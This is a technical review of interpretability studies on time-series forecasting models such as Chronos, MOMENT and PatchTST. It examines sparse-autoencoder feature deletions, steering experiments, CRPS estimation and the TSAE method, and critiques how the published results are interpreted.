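In practice the forecast is a handful of samples $s_1, \dots, s_M$. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) gives the usual estimate, which replaces the expectations with sample averages. Counting each pair of samples once, it can be written as

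$$\text{CRPS} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}|s_k - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j<k}|s_j - s_k|.$$

Suppose four runs predict 8, 10, 11 and 15, and the true value is 12. The distances to the true value are 4, 2, 1 and 3, which average 2.5. The differences between the six pairs of runs sum to 22, so the second term is 22/16, or 1.375, and the score is 2.5 − 1.375 = 1.125.

This estimate is too high when there are few samples, because dividing by $M^2$ includes each run's zero distance to itself in the average. The expected excess is $\mathbb{E}|X - X'|/(2M)$. With four samples that is an eighth of the average distance between two runs, and with 20 it is a fortieth. The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing by $M(M-1)$ instead, and would give 0.67 in the example. The correction works only if the samples are independent draws from the same distribution (*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing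 methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, 2026), as separate runs of Chronos are.

Mishra used four samples and lists this among the study's limits. Ansari and colleagues used 20 in their own tests. Subtracting the score before a deletion from the score after it cancels most of the excess. Some remains if the deletion makes the runs more scattered, because the added scatter slightly inflates the usual estimate. Noise is probably the bigger concern, because an average over four runs has more than twice the sampling error of an average over 20.

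CRPS is also in the same units as the series, so Mishra's scores can't be compared directly with scores on other datasets. A rise of 2 is serious for readings that vary by 5 but trivial for readings that vary by 500.

### The deletions

For the deletions, Mishra used the ETT readings from power transformers, which Ansari and colleagues had kept out of Chronos's training.

All 392 single deletions raised CRPS, which Mishra takes as confirmation that all the features are causally relevant. The largest rise, 38.61, came from deleting a feature in the middle encoder. When Mishra deleted features in groups, the two parts of the encoder behaved in opposite ways.

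| | Middle encoder | Final encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS before any deletion | 2.61 | 3.62 |
| CRPS after deleting 64 features together | 25.32 | 2.73 |
| Rise from deleting one feature | up to 38.61 | about 2.37 |

Removing fewer than 1% of the dictionary's features from the middle encoder made the forecasts nearly ten times worse, while removing the same number from the final encoder made them about a quarter worse. Mishra concludes that the most important features are in the middle encoder, rather than in the layer with the most labels. Because these features carry change-detection labels, Mishra infers that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt dynamics rather than recognizing periodic patterns.

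### A cost that every feature shares

The result of 392 out of 392 is a little suspicious, because some of those features presumably do nothing on ETT. With only four sampled futures, their measured effects should fall on both sides of zero by chance. If all the effects are positive, either every feature helps the forecast or something else in the procedure raises the score each time. The obvious candidate is the error introduced by swapping in the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activations. Every deletion includes that error if the "original" score in Mishra's formula is the untouched model's.

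The clearest evidence of this comes from the final encoder, where Mishra deleted 200 features one at a time. Each deletion raised CRPS by about 2.37, but deleting all 200 together lowered it by 0.01.

It seems by far the most likely explanation that swapping in the copy worsens the forecast by about 2.37 and the features themselves contribute almost nothing. Each single deletion would then show an effect of about 2.37, and a group deletion measured from the copy would show roughly zero. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Mishra interprets them differently. Redundancy can't explain the results, because if several features carried the same information, removing one would have little effect and removing all of them would have a large one, which is the reverse of what the tables show. The 200 effects could in principle cancel out when combined, but that would need a remarkable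 balance, and it wouldn't explain why deleting any one feature has nearly the same effect despite the features' different directions and levels of activity.

The starting scores also fit this explanation. An untouched model has the same score on a given set of windows, whichever layer the researcher plans to edit. The group deletions start from 2.61 in one layer and 3.62 in the other, so these are probably scores with each layer's copy already in place, though different windows or random samples could also produce a gap. If all the experiments used the same windows, the untouched model's score would be about 3.62 − 2.37 = 1.25. The swap in the middle encoder would then raise CRPS by about 1.36, so deleting a feature there that did nothing would still appear to raise CRPS by that much.

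We can therefore learn almost nothing about the feature from a positive result in 200 of the 392 deletions, just over half. In the rest, how much we can learn depends on how far the rise exceeds the one caused by the swap alone at that layer. Measuring each deletion against the intact copy, as Liu and Xie do, would remove the problem without any new training.

The same arithmetic makes the improvement in the final encoder less surprising. A score of 3.62 would be almost three times the untouched model's 1.25, so the copy had already damaged the forecasts before Mishra deleted anything. Removing 64 features repaired some of that damage, lowering the score to 2.73, still more than twice 1.25. Perhaps those features were adding errors that the true activation doesn't contain. But the gain doesn't seem very stable, since removing all 200 features left the score where it began, and with four samples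 some of it may be noise.

The final encoder layer may still matter just as much to the forecast, because the decoder receives information about the past through that layer's output, including anything the middle encoder contributes. If information about abrupt changes is critical in the middle encoder, it must still be present in some form in the final layer. It may be spread over so many features that no group of 64 or 200 contains much of it, or it may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to copy. The second possibility is quite plausible, given how much damage the SAE's copy does.

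### The large effects in the middle encoder

The middle encoder is different because replacing the activation with a copy can't explain a CRPS rise of 38.61. The copy scores 2.61 and CRPS can't be negative, so the replacement can't have raised CRPS by more than 2.61. If the single and group deletions used the same windows, removing the feature accounts for at least 36 of the 38.61. This very large effect is more notable because the later encoder layers could have compensated for the loss but didn't.

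The meaning of this effect is less clear. Deleting that one feature left the forecasts with a CRPS of at least 38.61, which is worse than the 25.32 left by deleting 64 features together. The strongest feature may not have been among the 64, removing the others may have offset some of the harm, or the two experiments may have used different windows. Whatever the reason, the effects of single features in this layer don't add up in a simple way, so it is risky to read them as a ranking of importance.

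The size of the damage is a reason for caution. A forecaster that had lost only its information about sudden changes would presumably still produce tolerable forecasts for quiet stretches, so its errors should be closer to those of a crude method, such as repeating the last value, than to fifteen times the starting score. Chronos can output values up to 15 times the average absolute value in its window, so an activation unlike any that occurred in training could send a forecast far outside the range of the data. Scoring a crude method on the same windows would help to show whether this happened. If the damaged model does much worse than the crude method, the deletion has broken the model's computation and not just removed information from it.

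Deleting a feature that is active at nearly every position would be especially likely to cause this kind of breakdown. Later layers would have come to depend on it during training, much as the rest of Yıldırım's forecaster seemed to depend on a fixed offset from its feed-forward block. Setting such a feature to its average strength instead of zero would keep the offset and remove only the variation. Liu and Xie use another helpful control, pairing each deleted feature with one that is active about as often but fits the named pattern less well.

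The critical feature in the middle encoder may track the current level of the series rather than changes in it. Deleting a level feature would be disastrous for almost any forecast, and the artificial level shifts could still have made it look like a change detector. The published numbers are compatible with this. Artificial series that stay at a high level from start to finish could distinguish the two, because a level feature would be active throughout and a change detector would not.

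### Abrupt change or repetition

Some findings by other researchers count against the claim that Chronos relies on abrupt change "rather than" on periodic patterns.

Ansari and colleagues tested the 200-million-parameter version of Chronos on artificial series made of sine waves. It accurately forecast both a single wave and a combination of three. They remark that Chronos models recognize seasonal patterns particularly well. This isn't surprising, since most of the 15 training datasets that the developers also used for testing are energy and transport series, which tend to be highly seasonal. The artificial training data also includes cycles with periods such as 24 and 168 steps, the lengths of a day and a week in hourly readings.

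*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) offers a more specific account of how Chronos might do this, reporting that much of the model's performance seems to come from copying stretches of its own input. Across 135 chaotic systems, Chronos's forecasts resembled earlier parts of the window more closely than did the forecasts of the best model trained specifically for the task. *Context parroting* (2025) turns this behaviour into a forecasting method with no neural network. The method finds the earlier stretch of the window that most closely matches the last $D$ values and uses what came after that stretch as the forecast.

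On a series with a daily cycle, the closest match to this morning is usually some earlier morning, so copying what followed reproduces the cycle without calculating that the period is 24 hours. If Chronos does something similar, it could forecast periodic series well without having any single feature whose strength indicates seasonality. The information would lie in which earlier positions the attention mechanism selects. An SAE applied to one position at a time could easily miss it, and deleting features with seasonality labels might do little harm to a forecast that depends heavily on repetition.

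The attention patterns give this some support. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, a later version of similar size and training data that uses patches. They gave both models a window that repeated one motif from a chaotic system. When Chronos predicted the next value, its decoder attended almost entirely to the most relevant part of the window, while Chronos-Bolt spread its attention more widely and forecast less accurately. They also found that encoders, which read a window in both directions, are generally better than decoders at preserving periodic structure.

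Some of their results fit Mishra's reading better. Chronos starts training with an unrelated random vector for each bin of values, and it never fully learns that neighbouring bins are close together. Nearly equal values therefore get more distinct representations in Chronos than in a model that takes in the numbers directly, which would make small changes stand out. The training loss also matters. When a series hops at random between 0 and 1, a model trained on squared error tends to predict something in between, whereas Chronos predicts one value or the other. A model whose forecasts jump sharply might well need good information about jumps.

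The two accounts may be compatible. To copy from the right place, the model has to line up the present with a similar moment in the past, and a sharp rise or drop is a much better landmark than a smooth stretch. Features that mark abrupt changes could therefore be essential for finding repetitions. This is speculation, but it shows that periodic patterns could still matter even if change features are important.

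Comparing deletions across layers can't settle this, because the layers differ in how accurately the SAE reconstructs their activations, how many features are alive and how much later computation depends on them. A fairer test would delete change-labelled and seasonality-labelled features from one layer, matched for how active they are, first on series with only cycles and then on series with only jumps. If Chronos doesn't rely on recognizing periodic patterns, deleting the seasonality features should do little harm to its forecasts, even on pure cycles.

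ETT alone can't provide this test, since a feature may look critical because these readings happen to contain many jumps, or few. Mishra acknowledges that the study covers only one benchmark and one model. Using one model may matter more here than it would for a language model, because later versions of Chronos use patches. According to Yu and colleagues, Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 values captures fast oscillations much less well than a version with single-value tokens, and its attention is less concentrated on the best match. Change detectors found in the original Chronos may therefore have no close counterpart in later versions.

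## MOMENT and Chronos-2: steering forecasts through features

Researchers can test whether a forecast depends on a feature by deleting the feature or by turning it up or down. *TimeSAE*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, turns features up and down in MOMENT-1-large. (The paper is separate from the method of the same name that trains an autoencoder on the input series.) MOMENT learned mainly by filling in missing patches, whereas Chronos learned by forecasting.

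The SAE is trained on MOMENT's residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The paper reports a sparsity of 99.9% and a reconstruction R² of 0.79. Raising or lowering certain features shifted the forecasts linearly, so doubling the change in a feature roughly doubled the shift. The paper calls these features "orthogonal control knobs" and concludes that the results confirm, for time series, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store concepts as directions in activation space.

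### What the two figures measure

A sparsity of 99.9% means that about one feature in a thousand is active at a time. In a dictionary of 8,192 features, that would be about eight, compared with the 64 that Mishra allowed for Chronos. But the percentage also depends on how many features never activate. A dictionary with 1,000 live features, eight of them active at a time, is 99.2% sparse. Adding 7,000 dead features would raise this to 99.9% without changing the reconstructions.

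R² compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their mean $\bar{h}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

An explained variance of 0.79 means the SAE misses 21% of the variance in the activations. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical reconstruction error is $\sqrt{0.21} \approx 0.46$ times the typical distance between an activation and the mean.

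R² also weights directions by how much they vary, which may have little to do with how much the forecast depends on them. Suppose one direction has a variance of 79 and 21 others have a variance of 1 each. An SAE that copied only the first direction would score 0.79 while losing the other 21. If the large direction carried the overall level of the series and the small ones carried the timing of its peaks, the copy would be useless for forecasting when peaks occur. Checking whether the copy keeps what the forecast needs requires swapping it into the model and measuring the forecast error, as Yıldırım did with PatchTST.

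### Why a linear shift is weak evidence

For a small change, almost any smooth network responds linearly. If $f$ is the rest of the model, $d$ a direction and $\alpha$ the amount added, then

$$f(h + \alpha d) \approx f(h) + \alpha J d,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivities of the forecast to each entry of the activation. This holds for a random direction as well as for a feature. The effects of two small changes also add up, whichever directions they use. Nor is it remarkable for two directions to be nearly orthogonal in a large space. With 1,024 dimensions, the width of Chronos-T5-Large, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value.

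A linear response over a wide range of steering strengths would be more informative, especially if random directions of the same length did not produce one. It would be even better if steering a feature labelled as a trend changed the forecast's slope but not its daily cycle, because that would be evidence for the label, whereas a linear response alone would not.

Even a very specific effect shows only that the direction can change the forecast. Suppose each unit of a feature's strength adds 2 to the forecast, and its strength on real series never exceeds 0.1. Setting it to 10 moves the forecast by 20, but in ordinary use the feature never contributes more than 0.2. The experiment measures how sensitive the forecast is to the feature, but the feature's normal role also depends on how much its strength varies on real data.

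Steering and deletion can be checked against each other. If the response is linear, the slope from steering predicts the effect of deletion, so removing a feature of strength 0.1 should lower this forecast by 0.2. Agreement on series where the feature is naturally active would be good evidence that the model uses it.

Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*. They found sparse features that align with coherent temporal patterns, but this alignment is only correlational evidence, and they call their work an initial step. The paper is probably the SAE study of Chronos-2 known as Divo et al., although its abstract mentions only pretrained time-series foundation models. It won one of three best-paper awards at the ICLR 2026 workshop *Time Series in the Age of Large Models*.

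### Steering without an autoencoder

Wiliński and colleagues (ICML 2025) steered both MOMENT and Chronos using two kinds of artificial series, such as sine waves and flat lines. They took the median activation for each kind separately at every layer and position, then added a multiple of the difference between the medians to the model's activations. This turned a flat line into a wave or gave it a rising or falling trend, and a mixture of two differences produced a wave with a trend. The outputs are forecasts for Chronos and reconstructions of the input window for MOMENT.

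Wiliński and colleagues found that a steering multiple of about 0.1 worked for Chronos and 1 for MOMENT. They had to steer all positions because changing a single one was not enough. Using means instead of medians made no notable difference.

That last result suggests that steering might insert a stored wave rather than switch on a general concept of periodicity. The waves the paper lists for this purpose all have an amplitude of 50, a period of 128 steps and the same starting phase, and differ only in their level. The difference of medians has a separate vector for each position, so it can contain that particular wave. Repeating the procedure with waves of mixed phases would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the crests would then mostly cancel out in the median.

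Steering with an SAE feature is much more constrained because the feature has one direction, shared by all positions. In Chronos-T5-Large, that direction consists of 1,024 numbers, whereas a full set of differences for a window of 512 values and 24 encoder layers has over 12 million. If raising one feature by the same amount at every position made a flat forecast periodic, the rest of the model would have to generate the wave. This would be better evidence for a concept of periodicity than anything in the artificial-wave experiment.

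Probes can also locate known concepts. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated series for seven concepts:

- a trend
- a level shift
- a change in variance
- a random walk
- a series in which each value is a fraction of the last one plus noise
- a sum of sine waves
- a sine wave that speeds up and slows down

At each layer of Chronos and MOMENT, researchers averaged the activations over all positions and trained a linear model on the averages to predict a parameter of the series, such as the slope of its trend.

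Most concepts became little easier to read after the second layer, but changes in variance kept getting easier to read in deeper layers. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT on every concept, and the two kinds of sine wave were the hardest to recover in both models, perhaps partly because the activations were averaged over positions. If an entry of the activation rises and falls with the wave, its average over whole cycles is the same for every frequency, so averaging removes the frequency information before it reaches the probe.

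Pandey and colleagues also tested combinations of concepts. In Chronos, the sum of the averaged activations for two separate concepts pointed in nearly the same direction as the averaged activations for a series containing both, with cosines close to 1 in most layers. They take this as a sign that the model composes concepts almost linearly. But the cosines could also be high because all averaged activations share a large common part. If that part had length 10 and each individual part had length 1, even the averages for unrelated concepts would have a cosine of about 0.99. A comparison with mismatched pairs would show how much of the similarity is specific to the concepts. The same study found that probes trained on single concepts do worse on mixtures, which fits poorly with simple addition.

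When the concept is already known and examples are easy to generate, a difference of medians seems a better starting point than an SAE. It requires no training and introduces no reconstruction error. An SAE may have no feature for the concept, or may split it among several.

The SAE is more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to generate. It could also break a known direction into parts. Waves are periodic, but they also have more variance and higher peaks than flat lines, and the difference of medians combines all three. If that direction consisted of one feature for fluctuation and another for a 128-step cycle, steering them separately would show which one makes the forecast periodic. To justify the extra work of using an SAE, a trend feature should produce a cleaner trend than the difference of medians does.

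### Models that work without whole layers

Neither kind of steering shows what the model would do without a component. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed components from five models: Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, Google's TimesFM 2.5, Datadog's Toto and Moirai. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its feed-forward block to the residual stream, so setting a component's output to zero removes its contribution. The researchers tested most of the models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 144,000 series, but used a smaller set of chaotic systems for Chronos because it is slow to run.

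Removing an entire middle layer did little damage to any of the five models, while the first and last layers were the most important. In TimesFM, removing every attention head in layer 10 left the error almost unchanged on nearly every dataset. Removing every head in the first layer raised the error by at least 25% on almost all of them.

Larger removals degrade the forecasts more, but less than one might expect. The table gives changes in CRPS and in mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is a forecast's average error divided by that of a naive forecast.

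| Model | Removed | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% of heads, 2 feed-forward blocks | +6.1% | +5.9% |
| Toto | 29% of heads | +3.5% | +3.6% |
| Toto | 43% of heads | +10.1% | +10.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% of heads, 6 feed-forward blocks | +4.2% | +0.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% of heads, 6 feed-forward blocks | +10.7% | +6.4% |

Individual results varied around these averages. The removals in the first row raised TimesFM's error by 5% or more on at least 52 of the benchmark's 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon.

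The choice of heads also matters a great deal. Bao and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer by a property of their weights called stable rank. For the matrix $A$ that determines how a head matches positions, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it is

$$\text{sr}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3, while values of 3, 0.5 and 0.5 give 1.06. A low stable rank means that one kind of match dominates, which can focus attention on a few positions. Heads with a high stable rank tend to spread attention widely, and in several of the most expendable layers, removing them worked better than removing heads with a low one. Removing the same number of heads at random from TimesFM made some forecasts much worse.

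Chronos could still copy earlier stretches of a series without its heads that had diffuse attention, but removing a single sharply focused head could break this copying. This supports the idea that Chronos's forecasts of repetition depend partly on where its attention goes.

Wiliński and colleagues had also found signs of redundancy, using a different method. In large models, neighbouring layers often have very similar activations, so the team kept the first and last layer of each similar block and zeroed the weights of the layers in between. After fine-tuning, the pruned MOMENT did about as well as the full one, with a squared error of 0.388 instead of 0.385 on one ETT dataset and 0.152 instead of 0.153 on weather. Unlike Bao and colleagues, they retrained the model, which makes this weaker evidence about the original, because the remaining layers could learn to compensate for the missing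 ones.

Features in the middle layers can be important even if the layers themselves are redundant. Removing a layer takes away only what that layer adds. An SAE trained on the residual stream, like Mishra's or the one for MOMENT, describes the sum of what all the layers so far have added, so deleting one of its features can remove information that came from every one of them. The severe damage from Mishra's deletions in the middle of the Chronos encoder is therefore compatible with the redundancy of middle layers. But if an SAE is trained on the output of a single block and the model does equally well without that block, none of the SAE's features can be indispensable.

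### When deleting a feature changes nothing

If deleting a feature has no effect, the model may not use the feature, it may have the same information elsewhere, or the feature may be inactive on the test series. Suppose a model forecasts a daily cycle with strength $\max(z_A, z_B)$, where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the strengths of features A and B, and both equal 1 on a series with a daily cycle. A third feature, C, is also active on this series, but no later layer uses it. Deleting any one of the three doesn't change the forecast. Deleting A and B together removes the cycle from the forecast, while deleting A and C does not.

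Restoring features can also separate them. With all three set to zero, restoring A alone brings back the cycle, but restoring C alone does not. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms for activation patching, A is sufficient but not necessary for the cycle. Doubling A would also double the strength of the forecast cycle, so a feature can steer a forecast even when deleting it has no effect.

Testing every pair this way is impractical, since a dictionary of 8,192 features has about 33.5 million pairs. Researchers could start with features that tend to be active together, but the backup may not be in the same dictionary. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which removing attention heads from one layer increased the effect of heads in other layers. A later layer could compensate for a deleted feature in the same way.

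The backup may also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If so, removing the feature from the SAE's reconstruction should make the forecast worse than it is with the intact reconstruction, but subtracting the feature from the original activation should not harm the forecast.

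## PatchTST: an autoencoder for several variables and ordered patches

The SAEs described so far process each hidden activation separately, without using information about which variable it came from or about the neighbouring patches. In October 2026, Liu and Xie proposed TSAE, which uses both kinds of information when it splits an activation into features. They tested it mainly on frozen PatchTST models for three ETT datasets with seven variables each and a weather dataset with 21.

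### Shared and per-variable dictionaries

With a single dictionary for all variables, training may use one direction for different patterns in different variables. A feature that marks a morning rise in electrical load might also be active on a brief spike in oil temperature. TSAE therefore has a shared dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$ and a small private dictionary $D_c^{\text{priv}}$ for each variable $c$, and it copies an activation as

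$$\hat{h} = D^{\text{sh}} z^{\text{sh}} + D_c^{\text{priv}} z^{\text{priv}} + b.$$

For each activation, the autoencoder uses the shared dictionary and only the current variable's private dictionary. In the PatchTST runs, Liu and Xie specified 1,792 shared features and 256 private features per variable, so 2,048 are available for any one activation.

No rule assigns patterns to the shared or private dictionaries. Liu and Xie expect recurring patterns to end up in the shared one, partly because the private ones are small, but their sparsity penalties seem to favor the private ones. On ETTh1 the penalty weight is 6.0 for shared features and 0.30 for private ones, and the ratio is the same on the other datasets. Each weight multiplies the mean gate signal in its dictionary. If that mean is taken over all the dictionary's features, the penalty for using a private feature is about a third of the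 penalty for using a shared one, so the autoencoder could learn a common pattern separately in each of the seven private dictionaries. Liu and Xie don't report how many of the active features are private.

Private dictionaries have a more basic problem on PatchTST. The network never receives the variable's identity, and Nie and colleagues also normalize the level and scale of each window. Two variables with windows of the same shape would therefore produce identical activations, and their forecasts would differ only in level and scale. TSAE could still describe those identical activations with different features for each variable. A private feature may usefully summarize one variable's typical behavior, but it doesn't correspond to a distinction in the model.

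Private dictionaries make more sense for iTransformer, a forecaster in which each token represents a whole variable and attention mixes the variables. Removing the private dictionaries raised the reconstruction error by 38 to 70% on iTransformer, but by only 8 to 15% on PatchTST. The comparison is rough because the number of active features also changed.

Private features also don't scale very well with the number of variables. Liu and Xie cap the total at 4,096 features, but the weather data would need 7,168 at the sizes above. The road-traffic data has 862 variables, so each would get fewer than five private features under this cap, even with no shared ones.

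### Gates and neighbouring patches

Both dictionaries use gates, as in a gated SAE, to avoid shrinkage, so that a feature's strength can track a property such as slope. But Shi and colleagues report that on language models, most of the gated SAE's better fidelity comes from better feature directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage. Gates could therefore help TSAE reconstruct activations without making its feature strengths much more accurate.

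A further problem is flicker, where features switch on and off between neighbouring patches that look nearly the same. TSAE penalizes changes in the code $z_p$ from one patch to the next:

$$L_{\text{temp}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_p \lVert z_{p+1} - z_p \rVert_1\big], \qquad w_p = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{dist}(\bar{x}_{p+1}, \bar{x}_p)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\bar{x}_p$ contains the normalized raw values in patch $p$, and dist is the root-mean-square difference between two patches. Identical patches get a weight of 1 and very different ones a weight near 0, so features can change when the series does.

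With $\sigma = 1$, as in the PatchTST runs, this condition is fairly weak. Two unrelated neighbouring patches whose values have a variance of 1 have an average squared difference of about 2, which gives a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the penalty still has more than a third of its full strength.

It also handles cycles poorly. PatchTST's patches usually start eight steps apart, which is a third of a day in hourly data. For a smooth daily cycle, the average squared difference is about 3 and the weight about 0.2, so a perfectly regular series looks less continuous than noise. In ETTm1, which is sampled every 15 minutes, eight steps cover only two hours, and the weight for the same cycle is nearly 0.9.

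The penalty can also bring back some shrinkage. A feature that is active on just one patch adds its strength to the sum twice, once when it appears and once when it disappears, so training can reduce the penalty by weakening the feature. A constant feature adds nothing, so the penalty favours features that never change. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in language models by smoothing only 20% of the features and using a contrastive loss. This loss rewards features that are similar to the previous token's but different from those of other texts in the batch, and a constant feature cannot differ between texts. TSAE smooths all its features and relies on the reconstruction term to keep them informative.

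### Fine-tuning through the forecaster

The main training stage minimizes a weighted sum, $L_{\text{base}}$, of the reconstruction error, the sparsity penalties, the neighbour penalty and two auxiliary losses. One auxiliary loss trains the gates through their own reconstruction. The other discourages both duplicate directions and private dictionaries that use only a few of their features.

None of these terms takes account of which errors matter to the forecast. Liu and Xie therefore finish with a second stage that runs the copy through $f$, the rest of the frozen forecaster:

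$$L_{\text{FT}} = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{fc}}\, \frac{\text{MSE}\big(f(\hat{h}),\, f(h)\big)}{\text{Var}\big(f(h)\big)}.$$

The added term compares the forecast from the copy with the forecast from the original activation. Training changes only the SAE's weights. Keeping the reconstruction error in the loss is sensible because different internal activations can lead to the same output, as Karvonen (2025) points out in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*.

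Liu and Xie call the fine-tuning stage short, but it can add more than a quarter to the number of weight updates. It allows up to 160 batches, while the main stage makes 20 passes over at most 30,000 activations in batches of 1,024, or roughly 600 batches.

### Six checks for a feature

Liu and Xie also propose TSEVAL, a protocol that ties each kind of claim about a feature to its own check.

| Check | What it measures | Claim it can support |
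|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Reconstruction error on the hidden activations | The features together preserve the activation |
| Coherence | Whether a feature is active mainly in particular variables and contexts | The feature has a consistent scope |
| Calibration | How well a feature's strength fits the closest of eight shape measures, such as slope or volatility | The strength tracks a measurable property |
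| Forecast sensitivity | Change in forecast error when the feature is missing from the copy | The forecast responds to the feature |
| Hidden control | The same deletion made in the original activation | The effect doesn't come from the SAE's copy |
| Input baselines | Comparison with saliency and occlusion maps | The feature adds information beyond those maps |

A feature can pass one check and fail another. Its strength might closely follow the slope but have no effect on the forecast, or the feature might change the forecast without matching any shape that people can name.

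Forecast sensitivity is the average forecast error when a feature is ablated from the reconstruction, minus the average error with the full reconstruction. It is zero for a feature that has no effect on the forecasts, but also for one that improves half of them and worsens the other half equally. Measuring how much each forecast changes, regardless of direction, would distinguish the two.

The hidden control may be unable to fail on PatchTST. A single linear layer turns the last activations into the forecast. If the SAE uses those activations, deleting a feature moves the forecast by the same amount in the copy and in the original. The control is informative only if the SAE uses an earlier layer. Liu and Xie report no results for this control or for the comparison with saliency and occlusion.

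### The comparison with four other SAEs

The main experiment compares TSAE with L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Liu and Xie tuned each method on validation data to use about 256 active features per activation, accepting 192 to 320, and then trained it with three random seeds. All runs on a dataset used the same forecaster.

The main measure is the normalized forecast-reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the forecasts made from the copy and from the original activation, relative to the variance of the original forecasts. The transition rate measures how much the code changes between neighbouring patches. Each cell below gives TSAE's average, followed by the best average among the other four methods.

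| Measure | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-reconstruction error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 5.10 / 5.33 (L1) | 2.70 / 3.66 (L1) | 5.00 / 5.50 (L1) | 2.52 / 2.84 (gated) |
| Transition rate (lower is better) | 0.073 / 0.143 (TopK) | 0.050 / 0.055 (gated) | 0.047 / 0.083 (TopK) | 0.019 / 0.031 (JumpReLU) |
| Selectivity (higher is better) | 0.639 / 0.612 (JumpReLU) | 0.327 / 0.335 (L1) | 0.615 / 0.638 (TopK) | 0.574 / 0.577 (JumpReLU) |
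| Correlation with physical properties (higher is better) | 0.541 / 0.653 (L1) | 0.571 / 0.752 (JumpReLU) | 0.571 / 0.598 (TopK) | 0.310 / 0.321 (JumpReLU) |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.624 / 0.567 (L1) | 0.595 / 0.520 (JumpReLU) | 0.673 / 0.608 (L1) | 0.768 / 0.725 (L1) |

On the ETT datasets, TSAE's forecast-reconstruction error is 4.3 to 26.4% lower than the next-best method's. The 4.3% difference, on ETTh1, is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. The 26.4% difference, on ETTh2, is well above that deviation, but TSAE used an average of 251 active features there and L1 used 195. The result on ETTm1 is more convincing because TSAE's error was 9.1% lower with fewer active features, 205 against 258 for L1.

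All five autoencoders produce very good copies, and the differences between them are small. Yıldırım's one-layer PatchTST has a squared forecast error of 0.378 on ETTh1 at 96 steps. If the forecasts have a variance of about 1 and the copying error is unrelated to the forecaster's errors, TSAE would add about 0.005 to that squared error, and TopK, the worst of the five on this dataset, would add about 0.011. TSAE would add about 0.0002 less than L1.

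Among the measures that are closer to meaning, TSAE comes first only on selectivity, and only for ETTh1. Selectivity is hard to interpret because it is an AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5, yet all five methods score about 0.33 on ETTh2.

More surprisingly, L1, the method with shrinkage, has a lower calibration error than both TSAE and the gated SAE on all four datasets. This may be because the check standardizes the values before fitting them. In the simplest case, shrinkage lowers every active strength by the same amount, and standardizing removes this constant shift. The check may therefore fail to detect the distortion that the gates are meant to prevent.

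On DLinear, the gated SAE had the lowest forecast-reconstruction error (× 1,000) at 6.88, followed by JumpReLU at 7.02 and TSAE at 7.91. The paper's text ranks TSAE second on reconstructing the activations, but its table shows TSAE third there too. Some of the gap between TSAE and the gated SAE may come from TSAE using fewer active features (215 against 314). The DLinear activations have no ordered patches, so TSAE ran without the neighbour penalty. Its main remaining structural difference from an ordinary gated SAE was the private dictionaries, which brought no visible benefit.

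### Where TSAE's lead comes from

Only TSAE was fine-tuned, apparently on the same ratio that the comparison reports as its main result. In Karvonen's experiments on language models, a brief fine-tuning at the end of SAE training cut the extra prediction loss caused by the copy by 20 to 50%. If fine-tuning cut L1's error on the ETT data by just 20%, the error would fall to about 4.3 on ETTh1 and 4.4 on ETTm1, both below TSAE's. On ETTh2 it would fall to 2.9, still slightly above TSAE's 2.7. Forecasters may respond differently, and finding out would require fine-tuning the other four methods too. Liu and Xie tested versions of TSAE without private dictionaries, without gates and without the neighbour penalty, but none without fine-tuning.

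TSAE also has more features than the other methods. As in those methods, 2,048 are available for each activation, but with seven variables TSAE has 1,792 shared features and 7 × 256 private ones, for a total of 3,584, or 75% more. Private dictionaries lowered the forecast-reconstruction error by 11% on ETTh1, at least as much as TSAE's whole lead on that dataset, and by 9% on ETTm1, about as much as its lead there. It is unclear whether this improvement comes from organizing features by variable or just from having more of them. A comparison with an ordinary dictionary of 3,584 features would have been useful.

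The iTransformer results are somewhat better evidence for TSAE's design. TSAE had an error of 3.01 with 253 active features, while the gated SAE had an error of 3.20 with 316. Liu and Xie describe the fine-tuning only for their PatchTST runs, so this lead may not depend on fine-tuning. TSAE's larger total dictionary could still explain the lead.

### Steadier features or fewer of them

TSAE has the lowest transition rate on all four datasets, but this may not mean that the neighbour penalty succeeded. As *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, features trained to be smooth will score as smooth by design.

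The penalty seems to do surprisingly little here, however. In a single-seed test on ETTh1, raising its weight from zero to the chosen value of 0.5 lowered the transition rate by 7%, while the number of active features fell from 280 to 255, or 9%. Relative to the number of active features, the code changed just as much as before. The penalty may simply have switched some features off. (Reconstruction improved slightly at the same time, so it could still be useful for training.)

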